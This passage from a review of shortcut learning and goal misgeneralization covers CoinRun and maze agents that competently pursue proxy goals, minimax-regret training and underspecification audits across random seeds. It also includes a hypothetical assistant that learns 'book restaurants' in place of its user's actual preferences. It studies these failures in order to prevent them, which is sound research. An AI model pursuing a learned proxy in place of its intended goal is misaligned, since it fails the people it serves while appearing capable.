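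Much larger datasets didn't solve this. Networks trained on 400 million and 2 billion web images still became 12 and 16 percentage points more accurate on cartons, respectively, when the researchers added the watermark. The researchers found watermarked cartons in the web data too, so the extra images added variety without removing the link between cartons and watermarks.

Three years later, *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to handle several shortcuts at once, still described their interactions as unknown. Alavi has since worked out a rule for a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength, which counts for the correct answer if the cue points to it and against it otherwise. Suppose the bird has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the watermark 1.5.

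| Cues that point to the wrong answer | Ordinary training | Watermark randomized | Background randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Watermark | 2 + 3 − 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Both | 2 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

The model answers correctly when the total is above zero. Randomizing the watermark makes it fail on birds with the wrong background, because the watermark had helped outweigh the background. The lowest total still rises, from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, randomizing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, and that the model classifies every group correctly once the intended cue is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. In the example, randomizing the background is enough to get every group right.

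Pretrained networks followed this pattern on real photographs. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The UrbanCars results also fit, since the loss with both cues wrong fell even when the researchers labelled only one shortcut. This later work suggests that a partial fix can still be worth making if the worst case is what matters, though it doesn't overturn Li and colleagues' finding.

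Both groups also found remedies that work for known shortcuts. Li and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and combined the layers' outputs, which cut the three losses on UrbanCars to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Alavi replaced both cues at random and reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 20.0% for ordinary training.

Neither remedy works against shortcuts that remain in the altered images. Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs and randomized four of them. When only the other four were misleading, accuracy was on average 42 points lower than with ordinary training. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that standard evaluations can miss such failures because they check only for shortcuts researchers already know about.

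## Reinforcement learning experiments on proxy goals

In reinforcement learning, an unintended rule can guide a long series of actions instead of a single answer. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Most experiments on proxy goals use simple games with procedurally generated levels, meaning that a program builds each level at random with new walls, obstacles and enemies. An agent can therefore train on millions of different levels, while the researchers decide which features never change.

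### Varied levels with a coin that never moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco and colleagues, describes the experiments in which agents ran past the coin in the game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always in the same place.

Training on varied levels made the agents skilful but did not teach them to pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because agents trained on too few situations tend to memorize sequences of moves and fail at everything in new levels. Varied layouts can therefore produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal instead of one that fails harmlessly.

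The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels. Agents trained with the coin moved in 2% of levels missed it far less often, and larger shares helped more. Since an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, the researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it slightly less often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

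Shah and colleagues, who coined the term "goal misgeneralization", repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. They placed the coin at random within the last 20% of every level, instead of moving it in a few levels. The agents then collected coins anywhere, including in parts of the level where no coin had appeared during training.

A similar change had much less effect in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The two games may differ in how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy goal. In a maze, going to the corner first is only a short detour if the cheese is a few squares away. In CoinRun, an agent that jumps over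 the coin and stays at the end of the level gets no reward, however close the coin was.

Another maze experiment tested which of two visual features the agent had learned to follow. In training, the agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward never separated colour from shape, so neither choice is wrong by that reward, and an agent trained with another random seed might choose differently.

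The proxy goal can also be a step towards the intended one. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was holding.

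An agent may have more than one proxy goal. These agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and showing or hiding the coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, moving away from where the critic's estimate was highest. Although they were trained on the same levels and rewards, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

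### Questions, shields and misleading partners

Goal misgeneralization can occur outside games and without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "x + y − 3". Each example included requests for the values of two unknown variables, followed by the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given "6 + 2", which has none, it output "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

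The prompt's instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known. But all ten examples contained at least one question, so "always ask something first" fit them as well as the intended rule did. A single example with no unknowns would have distinguished the two rules, which more examples with two unknowns could not have done.

Another of their experiments varied the length of training episodes. An agent earned reward by collecting apples and lost reward when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around, so they learned to gather shields. When tested in episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Longer training episodes helped because they included periods without monsters, when shields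 were useless. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200.

The short episodes contained some evidence against the proxy goal, since the agent received reward for apples and never for shields. That evidence had little effect because the agent's preference for shields barely reduced its reward while monsters were present.

Shah and colleagues also found a case that had not been deliberately designed. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it often had a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and received repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own rewards. The team that built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners. Partners that differed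 only in appearance or speed would presumably not have helped, since following them would still have worked.

### When pursuing the proxy goal is nearly optimal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a theory of how common distinguishing examples must be in reinforcement learning. An agent's return is its total reward in a level, with later rewards counting slightly less. Regret is again the shortfall from the best possible result, here measured level by level:

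regret in a level = best achievable return − return of the policy

In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. A distinguishing level is one where some policy that is best for the proxy goal has a regret of more than C, for some chosen constant C. Three more quantities matter, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- α is the share of distinguishing levels in training.
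- β is the share of distinguishing levels after training, when people use the agent.
- ε is the optimization tolerance, meaning that training may stop at any policy whose score is within ε of the best possible.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return over a fixed mixture of levels. If α ≤ ε, some policy satisfies both of these conditions while perfectly pursuing the proxy goal after training:

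average return in training ≥ best possible − ε

average return after training < best possible − βC

This holds because a policy that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.02, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the tolerance. If people later use the agent only in distinguishing levels where pursuing the proxy goal loses more than 0.9, its average loss there is more than 0.9.

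The theorem shows that training could return such a policy, but not how likely this is, because it doesn't account for the learner's preferences among policies. For a real network, ε is also unknown in advance. The proof does show why the training signal depends on more than the share of distinguishing levels. A policy's loss in training is α multiplied by its average regret in those levels, so many levels where pursuing the proxy goal loses little of the available reward can give a weaker signal than a few where it loses all of it.

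### Training against the worst levels

The second theorem concerns a different objective, minimax expected regret. Here an adversary chooses the mixture of levels in which the policy has the most regret, and training looks for the policy that makes this maximum as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within ε of the smallest possible maximum, then for any mixture of levels:

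average return ≥ best possible − ε

This holds because the agent in their setting can see which level it is in. A single policy can therefore be optimal in every level, with zero regret, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε even in its worst level. How rare a level was in the original training mixture makes no difference, since the adversary can choose it with any frequency. The researchers also prove the converse, that any policy with regret of at most ε under every mixture must be within ε of the minimax optimum. If the adversary is only approximately optimal, its shortfall is added to the bound.

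The guarantee limits how much return the agent can lose, so an agent could still pursue a proxy goal where doing so loses little return. In the researchers' mazes, each step of delay reduces the reward by 0.1%, so a 20-step detour reduces it by about 2%. With a tolerance of 2%, an agent that always visited the corner on its way to the cheese could satisfy the guarantee if the detour never exceeded 20 steps.

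An adversary that minimized the agent's return would not give this guarantee, because it could choose unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in around 80% of the adversary's levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in non-distinguishing levels. Maximizing regret avoids this problem because the best achievable return in an unsolvable level is zero, so the regret is also zero.

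### Thresholds for plain randomization

The researchers tested both objectives in three games played in 13-by-13 mazes. They mixed two level generators, one for non-distinguishing levels and the other for mostly distinguishing levels, and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The ordinary method was domain randomization, which trains the agent on levels drawn at random from the fixed mixture. The last column of the table shows roughly how large α had to be before this method stopped producing goal misgeneralization.

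| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

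Below these shares, agents did well in non-distinguishing levels and badly in distinguishing ones. They still reached the corner or the dish, or gathered surplus keys, so they had kept their skills and were using them to pursue the proxy goal.

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Even within one game, the share needed depends on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each showing one kind of thing, such as walls or the mouse. The researchers had put the dish's position in six grids and the cheese's in only one to favour the proxy goal. When the dish appeared in only one grid, domain randomization was fairly robust even with small shares of distinguishing levels. Repeating the dish made the proxy easier to pick up without changing the levels or the rewards. Many image networks similarly pick up colour more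 easily than shape.

Longer training helped a little. In the same game with α at 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped producing misgeneralization when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller values of α, agents trained with domain randomization for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than agents trained with most of the adversarial methods for 200 million.

### How the adversary finds distinguishing levels

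Computing the true worst mixture is impractical, so researchers approximate it. Their methods belong to unsupervised environment design, in which a program keeps choosing training levels to suit the agent's current weaknesses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two. Robust prioritized level replay alternates between searching for levels and training on them:

1. The program draws a batch of new levels from the fixed mixture, and the agent plays them without learning from them.
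2. The program estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. The agent trains on levels from the store, and the program updates their regret estimates.

If the mouse always heads for the corner, its regret is close to zero when the cheese is there and close to 1 when the cheese is far away. Levels with the cheese far from the corner therefore collect in the store and make up a much larger share of training than of the original mixture. The mouse then loses reward until it starts following the cheese. Nobody has to specify that the corner is a proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing.

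The second method, ACCEL, adds a step after each round of training. It makes 12 small random edits to the levels the agent has just played, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and keeps the edited versions that have high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones, but they couldn't make a non-distinguishing level distinguishing.

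In Cheese in the Corner, every version of both methods prevented misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed 10%. With exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. A variant of ACCEL whose edits reset most levels to the non-distinguishing kind did worse, which suggests that copying rare levels was an important part of the benefit.

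The adversarial methods took about twice as long to run because the agent also had to play levels it didn't train on. The longer runs of domain randomization in Cheese on a Dish suggest that extra computation alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Rare levels and wrong regret estimates

Each method except ACCEL with exact regret stopped working in at least one game when α, the share of distinguishing levels, was too low. Level replay can only repeat levels it has already drawn. If each batch contained 256 levels, one for each copy of the game running in parallel, a full run would draw about 3 million new levels. With α at 1%, around 31,000 of them would be distinguishing. With α at 0.001%, there would be around 31, too few to fill even 1% of the store. Some agents also did well for most positions of the cheese but badly for a few.

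Estimating regret was the other difficulty. The exact version needs the best achievable return in each level, which the researchers computed with an algorithm that finds the shortest routes. No such algorithm exists for most real tasks. The practical version uses the best return the agent has ever had in that level:

estimated regret = highest return so far − average return now

If the best achievable return in a level is 2.9, but the agent now averages 2 and has never scored higher, its estimated regret is zero while its true regret is 0.9. This error is likely in Keys and Chests, where distinguishing levels contain few chests and an agent seldom achieves a high return by luck. With this estimate, the program failed to favour distinguishing levels in that game, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. The error also seemed to harm ACCEL more than level replay, probably because ACCEL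 can change the training mixture more freely, so wrong estimates could distort the mixture further.

An agent can therefore fail to learn that pursuing a proxy goal lowers its return, because the more consistently it pursues the proxy, the less often it obtains a high return to compare against.

### Levels that nobody can generate or reward

The second theorem covers only levels that the adversary can choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows the proxy goal, but they do assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them. They tested this limit by starting from a mixture that contained no distinguishing levels. ACCEL still prevented misgeneralization when its edits could move the cheese, but failed when they couldn't. So a designer who can't name the proxy goal still has to build a generator that can vary the feature that goal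 depends on.

Knowing which features to vary in training is much easier for cheese in a maze than for most real tasks. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange someone's social life. If every meeting in training took place in a restaurant, the assistant could learn "book restaurants" instead of "arrange what she prefers". Training on a thousand restaurants, cuisines and groups of friends would not correct this, and few designers would have thought to include a pandemic. Any training set holds many features of the world fixed in this way.

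Choosing levels better can't help if no available level is distinguishing. Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma for this case. Suppose the intended goal and another goal have the same best policies in every training situation, but pursuing the other goal does great harm in some new situation. If a training method may return any agent that is capable enough to do well by its own goal in all situations, then it can return one that pursues the other goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that such cases need a different approach, and point to work on agents that recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

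A generator may also cover only some of the distinguishing levels. In one experiment, the researchers placed the cheese only within a small area around the corner during training, but anywhere during testing. The adversarial methods raised the share of these restricted levels and sometimes prevented misgeneralization, while domain randomization performed badly for every size of area. The theorem gives no guarantee here because the test levels lie outside the set the adversary could use.

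The method also needs the reward to be correct in those rare levels. In the experiments it always was, because the programs calculated it from the position of the cheese. In a real task, people may have written the reward with common situations in mind. Because regret is calculated from the reward, an adversary would also select levels where the reward is wrong and train the agent heavily on the error. Similarly, in the example of the vault whose camera a thief has tampered with, more labels of the same kind would strengthen the wrong rule. The researchers suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels.

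The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and the agent has time to open only one. The best policy for each level opens the right door, so an agent that can't tell the levels apart has substantial regret in at least one of them. An adversary can keep choosing these two levels, which leaves the agent with no incentive to reduce its regret on other levels once that regret is below this amount. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add the resulting gap to their bound and suggest a refined objective that would keep reducing the avoidable regret.

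### Better estimates of regret

Researchers have since worked on the estimation problem, though mainly to make agents more capable. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) studied mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal, so the agent must first fetch a key. Few random mazes require the key, and those that do become harder to find as the mazes grow. Methods that search through random mazes failed at the larger sizes. Mead and colleagues instead generate each part of the maze only when the agent first sees it, which makes it easier to tell which parts caused trouble.

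They also score levels differently. A level scores high when the agent's prospects turn out worse than its critic had estimated at some earlier point in the level. In principle, this could expose a proxy goal. If the critic predicts reward in the corner and none arrives, the shortfall raises the level's score even if the agent has never found the cheese.

However, the measure can give high scores to unsolvable levels when the critic's value estimates are too high, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This rule would also discard levels in which the agent always pursues the proxy goal and never reaches the intended one. They didn't test for goal misgeneralization, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

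A popular alternative has the same weakness. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, and *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a viable option for driving, where rewards are sparse and make regret estimates noisy. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a level, then:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

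The learnability score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. A distinguishing level scores about 0.05 if the agent reaches the cheese by accident in 5% of attempts, and zero if the agent never reaches it. Learnability might therefore work early in training, when agents still wander, and fail once the proxy goal is well established. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied it for goal misgeneralization.

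### Goals left over from earlier training

These methods change which levels an agent trains on, but the order of training can also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents trained on one goal object and others on two in succession. The researchers then tested each agent on every pair of 24 objects, including new colours and shapes, and recorded which object it reached first.

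The agent's choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave each object a score based on three-quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Both teams used convolutional networks, so the type of network alone doesn't determine which feature an agent follows.

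Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second one. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features only until their total is high enough. In a simplified version, the necessary total is 4, all values start at zero, and training changes each feature's value at the same rate.

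| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

After the third kind of training, the agent prefers a blue cross to a blue diamond, although its most recent goal was a diamond. Red already supplied half the necessary value when the second stage began, so the agent needed to learn less value for diamonds. The fitted model also lets the agent learn some features faster than others and lets features influence one another. It predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages even when the researchers had fitted it only to agents trained in one.

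By this account, adding a second task late in training may strengthen whatever the two tasks share, which could be the proxy. Training order seems to have a modest effect overall, since a version of the model without it fitted the choices almost as well. Brown and Young used one network design, one kind of maze and a single random seed per agent, and they didn't test whether training on distinguishing levels at a late stage can remove an established proxy goal.

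## Audits of models that already score well

Brown and Young trained each of their agents only once, so their results don't show whether a second run on the same mazes would have produced the same preferences. Auditors can answer that question for any model they have the resources to retrain. Without retraining, they can also test whether a model's answers fit the structure that generated its data, such as a street map or a law of physics.

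### The same training with new seeds

D'Amour and colleagues audited models built for practical use in four steps:

1. They trained the same model several times on the same data, changing only details that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed.
2. They checked that all the copies scored about equally on an ordinary test.
3. They ran the copies on stress tests, which examine a particular behaviour that users of the model need.
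4. They checked whether the copies differed more on the stress tests than on the ordinary one, whether ordinary scores predicted the differences, and whether chance could explain them.

If separately trained copies of a model get similar scores on the ordinary test but widely different scores on a stress test, the training is underspecified, because copies that had all learned the same rule would get similar scores on any test.

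D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of:

β − 1/D

We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. The three epidemics below all initially grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. At the peak, the share of people infected is 1 − (1 + ln βD) ÷ βD.

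| β | D | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 days | 5% |
| 0.3 | 10 days | 30% |
| 0.25 | 20 days | 48% |

The forecast a fitting program returns depends on its starting value of D. Counts from around the peak would separate the three forecasts, but more counts from the early weeks would hardly help.

The same thing happened with image classifiers. The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

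| Test | Standard network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied more than 20 times as much between copies of the standard network on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and ordinary accuracy didn't predict which copies would do well. The larger network was far more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied, and on photographs with altered contrast they varied more than the standard network's. Its extra training images may have raised average accuracy, but they didn't make its copies handle damaged pictures consistently. The two networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

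### Two medical models

One of the medical models detects eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies and tested them on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. The copies' performance varied more on these photographs than on the ordinary test. The new camera type supplied only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample didn't explain the difference. The researchers also compared how well two copies' predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two copies' results were nearly identical on the four camera types used in training but clearly different on the fifth, so training on four types hadn't determined how the model would behave on another.

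The second model uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Its training and test data came from 703,782 patients. Staff usually take blood in the morning, but they may take extra samples at other times from patients who need closer monitoring, so the time of a test partly indicates a patient's risk. This link would not hold in a hospital with different routines.

The researchers trained 15 copies, using three network designs and five seeds for each. All scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on the ordinary measure. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread out. In two copies that differed only in their seed, the changes mostly reversed predictions for different patients or at different times.

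In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so the model did not need this shortcut. The researchers removed the shortcut by withholding the time of day instead of collecting more varied records.

### One hundred copies of a language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on MultiNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. Their accuracy on the ordinary test ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but their scores on HANS, which tests for word-overlap shortcuts, varied widely. In each row below, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

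| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge thanked the baker. | The baker thanked the judge. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge by the baker saw the cook. | The cook saw the baker. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The judge was thanked by the baker. | The judge thanked the baker. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The first two rows show that MultiNLI didn't determine how the model should treat word order. In the third row, the 100 copies agreed almost completely on the wrong answer. Even copies that did fairly well on the first kind of pair failed on passives, perhaps because they had learned to treat the first noun as the one doing the action.

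Agreement between networks trained from different seeds doesn't show that they learned the intended rule. A strong simplicity bias can lead all of them to the same shortcut, as it did when networks relied on a digit and ignored the photograph beside it. They will also agree on a shortcut that predicts the training labels better than the intended rule does.

Differences in score between training runs can also mislead, because equally good models will score differently on a small test by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this chance variation from real differences by fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but only about 0.21 points would remain if the test set were infinitely large. The larger model's standard deviation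 was 2.24 points, and almost all of it would remain.

Luck of this kind can't explain a range from 0% to 66%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes further evidence that McCoy and colleagues' copies had learned different solutions. Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did well on word order were in a separate low-loss region of weight space from those that did badly.

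The seed used in pretraining matters as well. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models' scores correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then paired a sentence about each occupation, such as doctor, with one about a man and one about a woman, and measured how much higher each model scored the pair with the man. The correlation between these gaps and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and models that relied less on gender were about as accurate.

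### Colour, shape and a single colour channel

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also learn different goals from the same levels. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. Other researchers later trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze.

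The first 100 agents trained differed only in their random seeds. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and all preferred it to a blue line. When the line was green, many went to the line, while others still chose the gem. Agents with opposite preferences were equally good at getting through the maze.

The researchers trace this to the network receiving each image as three separate grids, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow light appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that relied on the green grid would notice a green line and overlook a red one. The textured backgrounds contained unequal amounts of the three colours, and when the researchers replaced them with plain black, the difference in how agents treated red and green lines disappeared. The choice of grid didn't explain every agent's preferences, but most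 agents had learned neither "go by colour" nor "go by shape", and a stress test built around only those two rules would have missed this.

A few of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line on a black background were very unusual, including one that preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable. If a goal appears in one run out of 500, there is a 98% chance that none of ten retrained copies will have it, and an 82% chance that none of 100 will.

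An audit of this kind can show that a dataset wasn't varied enough to determine a particular behaviour, but not what kind of variety was missing, because every copy trains on the same data. McCoy and colleagues suggest either training sets that cover more kinds of sentence or networks with stronger inductive biases, and the differences they found between copies are compatible with both. Researchers can get evidence about the cause by training many copies with different random seeds on each of several datasets, as Qin and colleagues did in the grammar experiments.

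### Street maps from taxi routes

A network may also score well without having learned the structure behind its data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained Transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan to find out whether the models would learn the map, which has 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a compass direction for each street taken.

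Nearly all the next turns the models proposed were legal, but this is weak evidence that they had learned a map. Suppose two players in a game drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. Two routes should allow the same continuations if they reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead, and different ones if they reach different places. In the table, a perfect score on each test is 1. The last column shows how often a model still reached its destination by legal turns when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by another legal one.

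| Training routes | Number of routes | Same place | Different places | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes after randomly altering street lengths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But shortest routes never show what to do after a wrong turn, and they leave out streets that no efficient driver would use. A model can do well on them by learning common stretches of route. That strategy is much less useful on random walks, which go all over the map.

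The three training sets differed in size as well as variety, with the random-walk set the largest. The models also differed in size. The first had 89 million weights, while the other two had 1.5 billion. Size alone probably doesn't explain the results, because the second model had far more weights than the first and trained on over ten times as many routes, yet did no better overall. The second and third models were the same size, but the third trained on three times as many routes. An experiment that held the number of routes and the size of the model fixed would settle whether variety made the difference.

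Training on random walks didn't give the model a complete map either. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the streets implied by its routes, some ran in impossible directions and others would have needed flyovers. They got a map much closer to Manhattan by adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, so the model's mistakes weren't just occasional slips.

The researchers saw a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on artificially generated games did well on both tests, while a model trained on championship games did badly. Good players avoid most legal moves, as efficient drivers avoid most streets, so championship games include fewer of the moves the rules allow.

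Changing the training objective can help even if the training routes stay the same. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several steps at once improved its score on pairs of routes to the same place. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a Transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. They prove that if it makes both predictions perfectly, its current state must contain all the information from the past needed to predict the future. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because a Transformer can look back at the whole sequence.

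### Ten million solar systems and no law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a much larger set of varied examples. They simulated ten million solar systems with different masses and orbits, and trained a Transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

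The researchers then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. None was close to Newton's, and three didn't involve distance. When the program was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

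Part of that gap may come from missing information. A planet's mass affects the force on it but barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the Transformer could hardly have inferred the mass from positions. But the direction of the force doesn't depend on mass, and later work found that models of this kind get the direction wrong too.

The simulated systems varied in many ways, but none could distinguish Newton's law from a simpler rule. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had described before Newton. A model that fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continues along it will predict correctly in all ten million systems. Systems in which heavy planets pass close to each other would distinguish the two rules, because the paths there aren't ellipses.

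### Changing the network instead of the data

Researchers have since obtained different results by changing how the network receives and uses its data. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) first examined how Vafa and colleagues had coded positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin started with an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and in the trained model's codes a circular orbit looked like scattered clouds.

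In a simpler problem with one coordinate, Liu and colleagues measured how well the codes reproduced true positions. For V bins and D training positions, the shortfall from a perfect fit was about:

0.52 × V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15

When the number of bins doubled, keeping the fit equally good took about 2.2 times as much data. With 7,000 bins, adding data eventually helped less.

They then gave the network plain numbers instead of bins and added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. With 100 past positions to look at, the network still didn't represent forces precisely. They next restricted it to the last two. Over a short time step t, Newton's laws give approximately:

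next position = 2 × current position − previous position + t² × acceleration

A network given only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse by geometry alone, and the acceleration is the only part of this formula it still has to compute. The table shows how accurately a linear function could recover each quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect.

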